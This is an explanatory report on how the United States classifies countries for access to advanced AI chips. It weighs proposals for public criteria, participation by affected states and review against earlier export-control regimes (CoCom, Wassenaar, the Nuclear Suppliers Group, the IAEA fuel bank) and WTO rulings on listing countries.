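# International rules on which countries may buy advanced AI chips: public criteria, participation and review

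## AI chips, export licences and the three demands

The United States government decides which countries may buy the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI), including chips made in Taiwan. It does this through country classification, sorting foreign countries into groups. Sellers may ship freely to some groups but need a government licence to ship to others. No international rule governs how the United States sorts them.

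*Rationed Intelligence* (2026), a Völkerrechtsblog article by the law student Shivam Kumar, proposes that countries be sorted by published criteria, that they help set those criteria, and that they be able to have decisions reviewed. Kumar takes no position on whether restricting chips is good policy. That is a separate question, because both strict and loose controls can be run fairly or arbitrarily.

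### What the chips do

An AI model is essentially a huge set of numbers, and building or using one consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip first developed for drawing images, does thousands of these multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. Advanced AI chips are GPUs, or similar designs, made for data centres. The American company Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Analysts still measure computing power in "H100-equivalents", named after the H100 chip that Nvidia released in 2022.

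The processing power behind AI is usually called compute, and a leading model needs a great deal of it both to train and to run. Training, in which the model learns from data, often takes thousands of chips working together, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) by Sastry, Heim and colleagues. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire estimates that the compute used for a leading training run has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. At that rate, a stock of chips just large enough to train a leading model today would supply less than a seventieth of the compute needed in three years. Producing one answer with the finished model takes far less compute than training, but a company serving a whole population needs many chips to run many copies at once.

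A country with few chips still has some access to AI. Its companies can rent chips in a foreign data centre, pay to use a foreign model, or download an openly released model and run it on a modest scale. Some specialised systems need little compute, as Sastry and colleagues point out. But the country cannot train a leading model itself or offer one widely from its own machines, and its companies can rent chips or pay for model access only as long as the foreign owner and that owner's government allow it.

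### Where the chips are

The newest figures by country come from *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. In October 2026, the group estimated from customs records that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18 percent or so.

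An older count by Epoch AI, for May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15 percent. It used a sample of large computing clusters that covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world total, so the difference between the two Chinese figures is not evidence of a decline. The older count also showed that Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in high-performance computing, now play marginal roles. Training is even more concentrated. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models in a chart that the writer Dror Poleg built from Epoch AI's database.

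Epoch AI calculated from chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Some of these companies' data centres are abroad, so a country can host many chips but own few of them.

All these numbers go out of date quickly. Stanford HAI put world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents in its 2026 report. By October 2026 the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

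### How one government controls the supply

Chips are physical objects, so they are harder to copy and send across a border than data or algorithms. A few companies also dominate the key steps in making them. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. A government with power over a few such firms can therefore restrict the whole supply.

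The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the American rules. If a Malaysian company orders a server full of H100s from a manufacturer in Taiwan, several things about the order determine whether it can go ahead.

One is how powerful the chip is. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, and an AI chip falls under the list's strictest entries when it crosses a performance threshold. The measure is total processing performance (TPP): the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of each operation, meaning the number of binary digits that the chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers allow faster but rougher arithmetic, and multiplying by the length puts fast, short operations and slower, long ones on the same scale. The H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is:

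1,980 × 8 = 15,840

On 16-bit numbers, the H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second, and 990 × 16 again gives 15,840. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives the same figure for the H200, a later version of the H100 with more memory and the same processing performance. The main threshold is 4,800, which BIS carried over when it adopted TPP in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The H100's score is more than three times that threshold. Some sources say it is "almost 10x" over, including Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), which measures against a lower limit.

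The server in the example has never been in the United States. American export controls still apply to it through the foreign direct product rule, which extends them to goods made abroad with American technology. BIS's version of the rule for AI chips sets two conditions. The item must be one of the listed chips or computers, and it must be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a plant that is itself such a product or whose major equipment is. Chip designers use American software and chip factories use American machines, so in practice every advanced chip meets the second condition. The rule covers goods "destined to any location worldwide", whereas some of BIS's similar rules for other goods apply only when the goods are bound for particular country groups.

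That worldwide reach gives the United States jurisdiction over the chip, but whether a shipment needs a licence depends partly on its destination. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule that BIS issued in November 2026, lists the destinations that now require one. They include Country Groups D:1 (countries that raise national security concerns), D:4 (countries that raise concerns about missiles) and D:5 (countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia). The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

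The seller of the Malaysian server must apply to BIS for a licence. If the buyer were the Malaysian branch of an American company, the seller could file reports instead. A company headquartered in a D:5 country falls under the licence requirement wherever it operates.

BIS's stated worry about the five countries is diversion, the movement of controlled goods from an approved buyer or country to one that is not allowed to have them. The worry has some basis. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in China. The wide range suggests that diversion is hard to measure, which matters if a country's access is to depend on it.

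The outcome of a licence application depends largely on the policy BIS has announced for the destination. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant should expect a refusal, while under case-by-case review BIS considers the particular sale. In January 2026 BIS adopted case-by-case review for sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below a set limit, which includes the H200 (BIS, 2026). Where such limits are set has large effects. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) calculated that proposed changes to the American limits could shrink the performance gap they create from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

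Kumar argues that a Taiwanese manufacturer would obey these rules for fear of the Entity List, the American register of foreign companies and institutions that BIS considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. Most technology firms depend on American software, customers and banks, and few could survive losing them. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that listing a firm imposes a licence requirement on exports to it. Kumar therefore overstates the rule in writing that no American may do business with a listed firm. The licence requirement is still enough to frighten a firm that needs American parts or software every week.

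In the November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS also warns governments that they could face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American system if they "tolerate evasion".

American control has limits. The Netherlands and Japan make equipment that every chip factory needs, and the United States needed both to adopt their own controls. No ally has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, as CSIS found, while China has been building one. A country that the United States turns down could also try to buy Chinese chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C is not far behind on paper, with a TPP of 12,032, but supply is limited. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and in December 2025 McGuire judged that China could not make enough 910Cs for its own market. For now,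 a state whose access depends on the American decision (an "affected state") has no other large supplier.

### The three demands

Kumar calls for "multilateral discipline", meaning international rules, binding or at least agreed, that would limit how a supplier state such as the United States uses its power to classify. Kumar argues that such rules need, at a minimum, a "principled and publicly stated basis" for classification, "meaningful participation" by affected states in setting the criteria, and "some procedure for review". These demands are worded so loosely that a government could meet each one in name while changing almost nothing, or could meet them by giving up a large part of its control.

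| Demand | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Public access criteria | A published list of which countries are in which group | A published test that an outsider could apply to a country and reach the same result |
| Participation by affected states | A period for written comments | A vote on the criteria |
| Review | Reconsideration by the office that made the decision | A ruling by an independent panel with power to overturn it |

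A country given only a list knows its position but not what would change it. BIS's test for chips is strong because anyone with the technical data can work out a chip's TPP and compare it with 4,800. BIS adopted this measure in 2023 after companies complained that the earlier calculation was unclear. Its standard for countries is vaguer: it justifies requiring licences for the five newly added countries by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". That is better than a bare list, but weaker than the chip test, because the phrase doesn't specify how much risk is normal or what a government would have to do to return to that level.

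A test can be clear and still exclude most countries, as "only countries with an American defence treaty" would. Clear rules can also be applied unevenly. One commenter asked BIS to publish figures on pending, refused and returned licence applications so that outsiders could compare practice with policy. BIS replied in 2023 that the law requires it to withhold certain kinds of information unless releasing it is in the national interest.

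Participation is weakest when it consists of comments on a rule already in force. Any company or private citizen can comment, so a foreign government's letter is one among many, and the agency can disagree with all of them. BIS defended this order in 2023, saying that it sometimes has to impose controls quickly and can amend them later. It followed the same order with the November 2026 rule, which took effect on 19 November and is open for comment until 19 January 2027. Participation would be stronger if comments came before a rule took effect, and stronger still if formal talks with affected governments came before drafting. It would be strongest if the supplier state could not adopt criteria that the voting states had rejected. Bilateral bargains don't count as participation in this sense, because a government that negotiates better access for itself may get its chips but has no part in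 writing the standard that applies to everyone.

BIS reviews licence applications, and it has promised to review its controls "on a regular basis" to see whether they still work. Neither kind of review meets the third demand, which requires that a classified state can start the process itself and have its own case reconsidered. Review by a separate office in the same government, or by a national court, would fall between the weak and strong forms of this demand. Even the weak form requires the state to know which office made the decision. In its announcement of the November rule, BIS (2026) described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, so a petition from Malaysia or Brazil to BIS might reach officials who had not chosen the five countries.

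The strength of review also depends on the criteria. A panel can check whether a country passes a published test, but if it has only a list of names, it can check very little, however independent its members are.

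## Export-control clubs and the countries outside them, 1949 to 2019

Supplier states were deciding which countries could buy sensitive goods more than seventy years before Kumar asked for rules on AI chips. They usually did this in clubs, small groups of supplier governments that agreed among themselves what to withhold. No club gave an outside country a way to contest a refusal. Nuclear suppliers and customers met in 1980 to write principles for supply together, but after seven years they had not agreed on any.

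### CoCom and its secret lists

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in November 1949 to keep strategic goods out of Communist countries. It began with seven members and had fifteen by 1953, including West Germany, Japan and Turkey. Unbound Medicine's *Coordinating Committee on Export Controls (COCOM)*, a reference entry, lists seventeen members in all.

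CoCom had no founding treaty. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of the 1979 volume *Technology and East-West Trade*, concludes that the founders probably never put their agreement in writing. At first, American aid held the group together. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion.

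CoCom sorted countries into two groups, Communist targets and everyone else, and its members published no standard for moving from one to the other. They did change how they treated particular targets. During the Korean War they controlled exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union. They dropped the difference in 1957, but not because China had met a published standard.

CoCom's members sorted goods much more carefully. Their industrial list had separate grades for embargoed items, items they could sell in limited quantities, and items they could sell if they watched how the buyer used them. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, fell to 118 in July 1958 and later settled at around 150. CoCom kept both its lists and the debates behind them secret. The debates stayed secret, but anyone could work out what the lists covered by taking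 the published American control list and removing the items marked as controlled by the United States alone.

The excluded countries obtained some controlled goods through exceptions. A firm in a member country asked its government to allow a particular sale, the government took the request to a weekly meeting in Paris, and every member had to agree. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The United States was reputed to be the strictest member but made about half the requests, perhaps because its firms led the world in computers. Buyers had no standing to apply, so a Polish ministry that wanted a computer needed a Western exporter willing to do so.

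Every CoCom member, even Luxembourg, had a veto, the strongest possible form of participation, while countries outside CoCom had no say in its decisions. Sweden and Switzerland stayed out to protect their neutrality, but they avoided sales that might cause a serious confrontation with CoCom's members, so they partly followed rules on which they had no vote. The target countries had the weak form of public criteria, a list they could piece together for themselves, and no form of review.

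### What changed with Wassenaar

CoCom's members abolished it on 31 March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. In July 1996 a larger group of countries adopted the founding rules of its replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and "dual-use" goods (civilian goods with military uses). These rules, the *Initial Elements* (1996), and the lists of controlled goods are public.

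Members must control everything on the lists, but they have no common list of countries. Under the founding rules, the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states", and each member has "sole responsibility" for granting or refusing a licence. If Germany, for example, refuses to let a firm sell a sensitive machine tool to a buyer in Pakistan, it must notify the other members within 60 days. France may still approve an essentially identical sale the next month, and its only duty is to notify the other members within 60 days.

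The German notice goes to every member, and the template for such notices includes the reason for the refusal. Members keep this exchange confidential. Other suppliers can learn why Germany refused, but the arrangement gives Pakistan no right to find out.

CoCom's veto over individual sales had depended on a shared enemy. The CIA observed in a since-declassified paper that requiring unanimity made CoCom more effective when its members agreed on the extent of controls, but let any one country block the rest when their interests diverged. Wassenaar's members had much less in common. Russia was a founding member, although the Soviet Union had been CoCom's main target, and neither the United States nor Russia was likely to give the other a veto over its exports. That is probably why the members could agree on which machine tools were sensitive but let each government choose its own customers.

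Wassenaar members still make joint decisions by consensus, including changes to the control lists and the admission of new members, and this requirement has left the group deadlocked since 2022. Classifying countries became a matter for each government. The United States sets its own country groups, and a country that objects to its place in them can't take the matter to Wassenaar.

The move from CoCom to Wassenaar widened participation by number of members, which Unbound Medicine's entry calls "expanded membership". Wassenaar had 33 founding members and 42 by the end of 2017, when India joined. Poland, Hungary and Russia gained a vote on the kind of list that CoCom had used against the Soviet bloc.

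The Wassenaar Arrangement did much less for countries that mainly buy. It is formally open "on a global and non-discriminatory basis", but according to its summary, an applicant must produce or export arms or industrial equipment, maintain non-proliferation policies, adhere to the relevant treaties and regimes, and have effective export controls. The founding rules treat such criteria as only some of the factors to consider and require every existing member to consent, so a country could meet all the criteria and still be refused. In 2019 the members did not include Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, the five countries that the United States would single out in its chip rule of November 2026.

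Membership also gave governments less power than before, because Wassenaar members can't block each other's sales the way CoCom members could. Joining doesn't entitle a country to buy anything either, although a good record as a member is supposed to count in its favour. More governments took part, but they no longer decided together who could buy the goods.

### The nuclear bargain

Nuclear suppliers' customers had a stronger case, because they had a promise in a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear-weapon states, and every other party agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires those other parties to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections through which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. It also forbids any party to export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed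 for producing or using it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material.

Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. An expert group that reported to the IAEA (2005) judged that the treaty would never have been adopted without a bargain on peaceful uses and disarmament. This was a fairly good rule for deciding which countries could buy, because it was public and the buyers had agreed to it by joining the treaty.

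The dispute began when suppliers added conditions to nuclear exports. In May 1974 India, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Later that year the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to form what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. About fifteen governments met in London in 1975. Fischer recounts in *History of the IAEA* that France would attend only if the meetings were closed. The secrecy made importing countries more suspicious.

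The group published its guidelines in September 1977. Exporters were to require safeguards on plants that a customer built with transferred technology, and physical protection for nuclear material. Customers needed the original exporter's consent before re-exporting. The guidelines called for "restraint" in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technologies, which can produce bomb material. Fischer writes that in practice this halted all authorised exports of these technologies for many years. The guideline did not specify what a country had to do to qualify for them.

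Treaty members also complained because the guidelines treated non-nuclear-weapon states the same whether or not they had joined the treaty, so a country that had given up the bomb got no better terms for doing so. The United States then passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which in effect required it to renegotiate almost all its existing supply agreements. Many developing countries attacked both the guidelines and the act at the treaty's review conference in 1980, as did Switzerland, which was having trouble getting American consent to reprocess its spent fuel.

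After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, the suppliers adopted a much clearer test. They would export nuclear goods to non-nuclear-weapon states only if those states had comprehensive safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear material and not just its imports. In 1995 the parties to the treaty agreed to the same condition for supply, as the Acronym Institute reported. Most of these parties were importers. They agreed after the suppliers had written and applied the test, but their agreement gave it a standing that the 1977 guidelines had lacked.

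In 2008, after a campaign by the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its requirement that buyers accept comprehensive safeguards. India had never accepted such safeguards or joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The group's criteria were strong and public, but it published no standard that another country could meet to earn the same exemption. Importing countries took no part in writing the group's rules, and a country that was refused had no procedure for review.

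### Seven years without an agreement

The anger of the late 1970s led the IAEA's governing board to set up the Committee on Assurances of Supply in June 1980 to advise on how to make nuclear supplies more predictable, on non-proliferation terms that both sides accepted. Any IAEA member could take part. About 50 did, according to the United Nations' *Preparation of the Conference* (1982), and they agreed to make every effort to decide by consensus. One working group drafted principles for nuclear cooperation. Another worked on emergency mechanisms for countries whose supplies had stopped, and Yugoslavia contributed a proposal.

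For a while the committee seemed to be making progress. In April 1982 it went through the draft principles one at a time, found widely acceptable wording for several of the hard ones, and told the board that there were "good prospects" for a consensus document. But delegates had accepted the new wording subject to agreement on the whole document, so a dispute over one principle could hold up all the others.

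The main dispute was over the conditions importers had to accept. The main suppliers wanted, at a minimum, safeguards on whatever they sold and on the nuclear material made with it. The United States, Canada, Australia and the Scandinavian countries insisted on comprehensive safeguards for non-nuclear-weapon states. Importers outside the treaty wanted as few restrictions as possible, and Fischer reports that some would have been happy with no safeguards at all. Even treaty members resented the 1978 American law, which had shown that a supplier could demand new terms mid-contract.

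In 2005 the IAEA's expert group reviewed this committee and several similar efforts, and concluded that they had failed mainly because the parties could not agree on which commitments would entitle a state to take part. It also pointed to a split between countries that planned to reuse plutonium as fuel and countries that did not. Demand then fell as fewer countries built reactors. Nuclear fuel became a buyers' market, and most customers could get what they needed if they accepted comprehensive safeguards. The slump better explains why governments stopped trying than why they had not succeeded by 1982, when the negotiators were most hopeful.

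In September 1987 Iran complained that the committee had produced no acceptable system in more than five years. According to the IAEA's *Provisional Record of the Two Hundred and Ninety-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1988), Iran's delegate argued that developing countries benefited less the more they fulfilled their treaty obligations. Iran was an awkward advocate for this view, since IAEA inspectors reported in 2003 that it had been concealing nuclear work since the 1980s.

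This body offered affected states more participation than any other in this history, but it produced no criteria. The suppliers also disagreed with one another over how strict to be, and they would have had to settle that even without the customers present, so the failure does not show that including customers made agreement impossible. In 2005 the expert group still recommended that governments develop multilateral export controls transparently, "engaging all States".

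### The same quarrel over chemicals and germs

A similar dispute concerns the Australia Group, in which supplier governments have coordinated controls on chemicals, disease agents and related equipment since 1985. They formed it after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 both contain promises of peaceful exchange much like the one in Article IV. Iran, Cuba, Pakistan and others therefore argued that a private club had no right to restrict trade with countries that had joined the treaties. The group's members replied that the same treaties forbid them to help anyone acquire such weapons, and that they can't meet this obligation without export controls.

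In 1992 the members of the Australia Group promised to review their export controls, with the aim of lifting them for countries that fully complied with the Chemical Weapons Convention. They kept the controls, and each member continued to decide for itself which buyers were safe. The group publishes its control lists and guidelines, but countries outside it cannot vote on them or appeal. India, once a critic of the group, gained a vote when it joined in January 2018.

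### The fuel bank

The idea of assured nuclear supply came back in the 2000s on a much smaller scale. The IAEA would keep a reserve of low-enriched uranium (LEU), the material for ordinary reactor fuel, and sell it to countries whose supply had failed, rather than set rules for the whole trade. A country that trusted the reserve would have less reason to build an enrichment plant, which can also make material for bombs. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation, offered $50 million in 2006 if IAEA members gave another $100 million.

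Many developing countries distrusted these fuel-supply proposals. Some early ones would have required recipients to give up enrichment, and even later versions looked to them like a way to keep the technology in a few hands. In November 2009 the IAEA's board, which traditionally decides by consensus, had to vote on a similar reserve that Russia was offering. The board approved it by 23 votes to 8. Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela voted against, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *IAEA approves Russian fuel bank proposal* (2009).

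The IAEA board approved the agency's own fuel bank on 3 December 2010, with 28 votes in favour, none against and six abstentions. By then the plan explicitly assured countries that using the bank "shall not require giving up the right" to a national fuel programme. The new wording may have softened the opposition, but the country-by-country record in Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* shows that none of the eight opponents of 2009 voted in favour. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained, Pakistan was absent, and the other three had left the board.

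The conditions for receiving fuel had also become stricter. A 2009 draft required only a safeguards agreement covering the LEU itself, which, as the Carnegie Endowment (2009) pointed out, would have opened the bank to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The final version does not. The IAEA's *Use of LEU stored at the bank* sets out five criteria:

1. Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of LEU to a nuclear power plant.
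2. The country cannot get LEU from the market, from another government or by any similar means.
3. The IAEA's most recent safeguards report found that the country had not diverted declared nuclear material, meaning that none had left peaceful use.
4. The board is not considering any issue about safeguards in that country.
5. The country has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and it will apply to the LEU supplied.

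The country must also sign a supply agreement and pay the full cost of restocking the bank.

An outsider could apply these criteria much more easily than a phrase like "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Anyone can check whether a country has a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The finding on diversion comes from an international inspectorate, whereas BIS judges the risk for chips itself. The criteria have two weaknesses. They do not define "exceptional circumstances", and under the condition about open issues, a country could lose its eligibility because the board was still discussing an unproven allegation.

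The nuclear fuel bank's comprehensive-safeguards condition excludes India and Pakistan. AFP's *UN watchdog approves nuclear fuel bank* (2010) reported that Pakistan rejected the conditions. India voted for the bank anyway and said it wanted to take part as a supplier.

The IAEA's Director General alone decides whether a request meets the criteria, and keeps the board informed. The applicant therefore avoids a vote among the board's 35 governments, some of which may have caused its supply problem. However, the published procedure includes no appeal against the Director General's decision. A refused country could complain to the board, but the criteria do not require the board to reopen the case.

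The bank received its uranium in 2019 at a plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, and nobody appears to have used it. The plant's operator said that no country had requested fuel since the opening in December 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. In May 2026, The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Offers the IAEA a Practical Option on Iran* still put the stock at 90 tonnes.

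The IAEA designed the reserve for rare use, so the lack of use does not necessarily mean it has failed, and it may reassure countries just by existing. But no Director General has yet had to accept or refuse a request, so the criteria have not been tested in a contested case. The bank could also fill only one typical power reactor before it needed restocking, since Horner gives 60 to 80 tonnes as roughly the amount for one full core.

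## When listing a country came to require reasons and a hearing, 1998 to 2013

No court examined how CoCom or the nuclear suppliers chose their customers. The World Trade Organization (WTO), founded in 1995, judges disputes between governments, and in 1998 it ruled on how the United States decided which countries could export shrimp to it. Over the next fifteen years, courts and officials faced similar questions about tariff cuts for poor countries, frozen bank accounts and money laundering. Each time, someone harmed by a list wanted to know the reasons and have a chance to answer them.

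### Shrimp and sea turtles

Sea turtles drown in the nets that trawlers drag for shrimp. The United States required its own trawlers to fit turtle excluder devices (TEDs), which let a trapped turtle escape. In 1989 Congress added an import ban, known as Section 609, on shrimp caught in ways that harm turtles. The ban exempted countries that the State Department certified each year. A country qualified if its fishing posed no threat to turtles, for instance because none lived in its waters. It also qualified if it had a programme comparable to the American one and its boats caught turtles at a comparable rate.

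At first the State Department applied the law only to fourteen countries in the wider Caribbean region, and gave them three years to adapt. After an environmental group sued, an American court ordered the department in December 1995 to apply the ban worldwide by 1 May 1996, which gave all other exporters four months. India, which estimated it had about 47,000 mechanised nets, complained to the WTO along with Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand.

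The case concerned two articles of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods. Article XI forbids most import bans. Article XX permits exceptions for purposes such as conservation, but its opening paragraph forbids states to apply these measures in a way that amounts to "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail". The United States argued that its purpose justified the distinction, since only shrimp fleets without TEDs endanger turtles. In *United States* (1998), usually called *US–Shrimp*, the WTO Appellate Body accepted that the ban served a legitimate purpose but ruled against the United States because of how it had applied the ban.

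One problem was that officials certified only countries whose rules were essentially the same as the American ones, although Congress had asked for comparable programmes. They turned away shrimp caught with TEDs if the country it came from lacked a certificate. The United States had also negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas without seriously trying to negotiate with the four complainants, and it had given the Caribbean group more help with the technology.

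The procedure was worse, because State Department staff made their own inquiries and then decided without giving the applicant country a formal opportunity to be heard or to answer arguments against it. The department issued no written decision and gave no reasons. It published a list of the countries it had certified, and refused countries, including Australia, Pakistan and Tunisia, found out by not being on it. They could not seek review or appeal. The WTO Appellate Body called the process "singularly informal and casual" and held that it denied the refused countries "basic fairness and due process".

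For these procedural points the judges drew on Article X:3 of GATT. It requires members to administer their trade rules in a "uniform, impartial and reasonable manner" and to maintain tribunals or procedures for reviewing official decisions on customs matters. The judges found the American process contrary to "the spirit, if not the letter" of that article. They did not formally find a breach of it, but they did find arbitrary discrimination under Article XX. They reasoned that a state relying on an exception is suspending other members' treaty rights, so it must be especially careful about due process.

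The ruling addressed reasons, review and participation, all of which Kumar would later demand for chips. The judges insisted on reasons and review but were less demanding about participation. They faulted the United States because the State Department had shaped the policy without the exporting countries, but they did not give those countries a vote on it.

### What the United States changed

The United States kept the law and the ban but replaced the procedure in July 1999, through the US Department of State's *Revised Guidelines for the Implementation of Section 609 of Public Law 101-162* (1999).

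| Failing found in 1998 | Procedure from 1999 |
|---|---|
| No formal chance to be heard | American officials try to visit each country seeking certification for a turtle programme, and end the visit by meeting its officials. More meetings follow on request |
| No reasons | By 15 March, a country that seems likely to fail gets a written explanation and suggested remedies, and has until 15 April to respond |
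| No notice of refusal | After the decision on 1 May, each applicant gets written notice. A refusal includes reasons and the steps needed to qualify |
| No review or appeal | A refused country can ask for reconsideration at any time |

Reconsideration is the weakest of these changes, because the department that refused to certify the country also considers its request. But if the country provides evidence that it has fixed the problem, American officials must visit as soon as they can arrange it, and if the visit confirms the evidence, they must certify the country immediately.

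The department published its proposals in March 1999 and took comments before adopting them. It received eleven sets of comments, including some from the governments of Australia, India, Malaysia and Thailand, and printed answers to them. This was better than BIS's practice of taking comments on chip rules after they take effect, although it led to only modest changes.

The new standard was fairer but harder for outsiders to check. A country could now qualify without TEDs if it showed that its own methods were comparably effective. One commenter wanted to require any alternative to save 97 percent of turtles, which the commenter said was the rate for properly installed TEDs. The department replied that such a number might suit a different design of net, but not a measure like closing an area to fishing. It was also asked how long a scientific study had to last to be of "sufficient duration",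 and said it would depend on the study. A government that wants public criteria for chip access may have to choose between a number that anyone can check and a standard that takes account of how countries differ.

Malaysia challenged the new system and lost in the WTO Appellate Body's *United States* (2001). It argued that the United States had to conclude an agreement on protecting turtles before it could enforce an import ban. The judges answered that this would give every country in the negotiations a veto over whether the United States could comply with WTO rules. The United States had to make serious, good-faith efforts to negotiate, comparable to those it had made in the Americas. By then it had taken part in and helped pay for talks on the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia.

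Malaysia also objected that one country had written the standard alone. The WTO Appellate Body replied that this could not be enough to condemn a measure, because many of the exceptions in Article XX involve conditions that an importing country sets by itself. The measure had to leave exporters room to meet the standard in their own way, and the phrase "comparable in effectiveness" did so.

A third complaint was that the guidelines ignored Malaysia's circumstances, since its turtles died in nets meant for fish, not shrimp. But Malaysia had never applied for certification, so the judges had no refusal to examine. They approved the system as long as the United States kept trying to reach an agreement. Nobody asked on appeal whether reconsideration by the same department was adequate review.

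### The twelve drug countries

The next case was about a list of countries that had no test for inclusion. Rich countries often charge lower tariffs on goods from developing ones, under arrangements called the Generalized System of Preferences (GSP). The European Communities, the legal forerunner of the European Union (EU), went further for twelve countries and let in many of their goods duty-free, saying that these countries needed help against the drug trade. Eleven were in Latin America and the twelfth was Pakistan. India, which competes with Pakistan in textiles, complained.

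Such preferences depart from GATT's rule that a member must treat all other members alike. A 1979 decision known as the Enabling Clause allows them if they are "generalized, non-reciprocal and non discriminatory". It also requires rich countries to design them to "respond positively to the development, financial and trade needs of developing countries". A WTO panel agreed with India that these words required rich countries to give every developing country identical preferences, with narrow exceptions.

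In *EC–Tariff Preferences* (2004), the WTO Appellate Body reversed the panel on this point. It held that a rich country may give some developing countries larger tariff cuts than others because their needs differ, but must offer the same terms to all countries in the same situation. The need has to meet an objective standard, such as wide recognition in international agreements, and the rich country's assertion alone is not enough. Tariff cuts must also be a suitable way to relieve the need.

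The European Communities still lost, because it could not show that it had treated similar countries alike. The regulation named the twelve countries, and another country could join only if the Europeans amended it. It contained no criteria for choosing a country, or for dropping one that had solved its drug problem. When India asked for the criteria during the case, the European Communities replied that they were "not contained in a public document". The same regulation did set out criteria and an application procedure for its special preferences for labour rights and environmental protection. The WTO Appellate Body observed that because the regulation did not set out criteria for the drug preferences, there was "no basis to determine" whether those criteria were discriminatory.

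This is the clearest ruling in favour of public access criteria. It required the classifying state to have a test and a way for countries to get onto the list, but not to consult anyone or provide an appeal.

### How the Europeans answered

In 2005 the EU replaced the drug preferences with a scheme called GSP+. To qualify, a country had to meet a numerical test of economic vulnerability and ratify 27 international conventions on subjects such as human rights, labour, the environment and drugs. Eleven of the twelve countries that had received the drug preferences qualified, as did others such as Mongolia and Sri Lanka. Pakistan failed the vulnerability test because its share of the EU's preferential imports was too large.

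The Cambridge lawyer Lorand Bartels argued in *The WTO legality of the EU's GSP+ arrangement* (2008) that this version still broke WTO rules because its criteria did not meet the Appellate Body's test. He also pointed out that countries had to apply by a fixed date, after which the list was closed again. A 2012 reform removed the deadline, so countries can now apply at any time.

The same reform raised the limit on a country's share of preferential imports from 1 to 2 percent. This allowed Pakistan, which the EU had previously favoured by name, to join in 2014. Anyone could check a country's share against either limit, but the EU had chosen both. Publishing a test makes favouritism easier to see without preventing whoever writes the test from setting it with particular countries in mind.

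The scheme also has rules for taking preferences away. If the European Commission, the EU's executive, thinks a country is failing to honour the conventions, it must publish a notice with its grounds, inform the country and give it time to respond. Sri Lanka lost its preferences under an earlier version of these rules in 2010, after a Commission investigation into human rights. It regained them in 2017.

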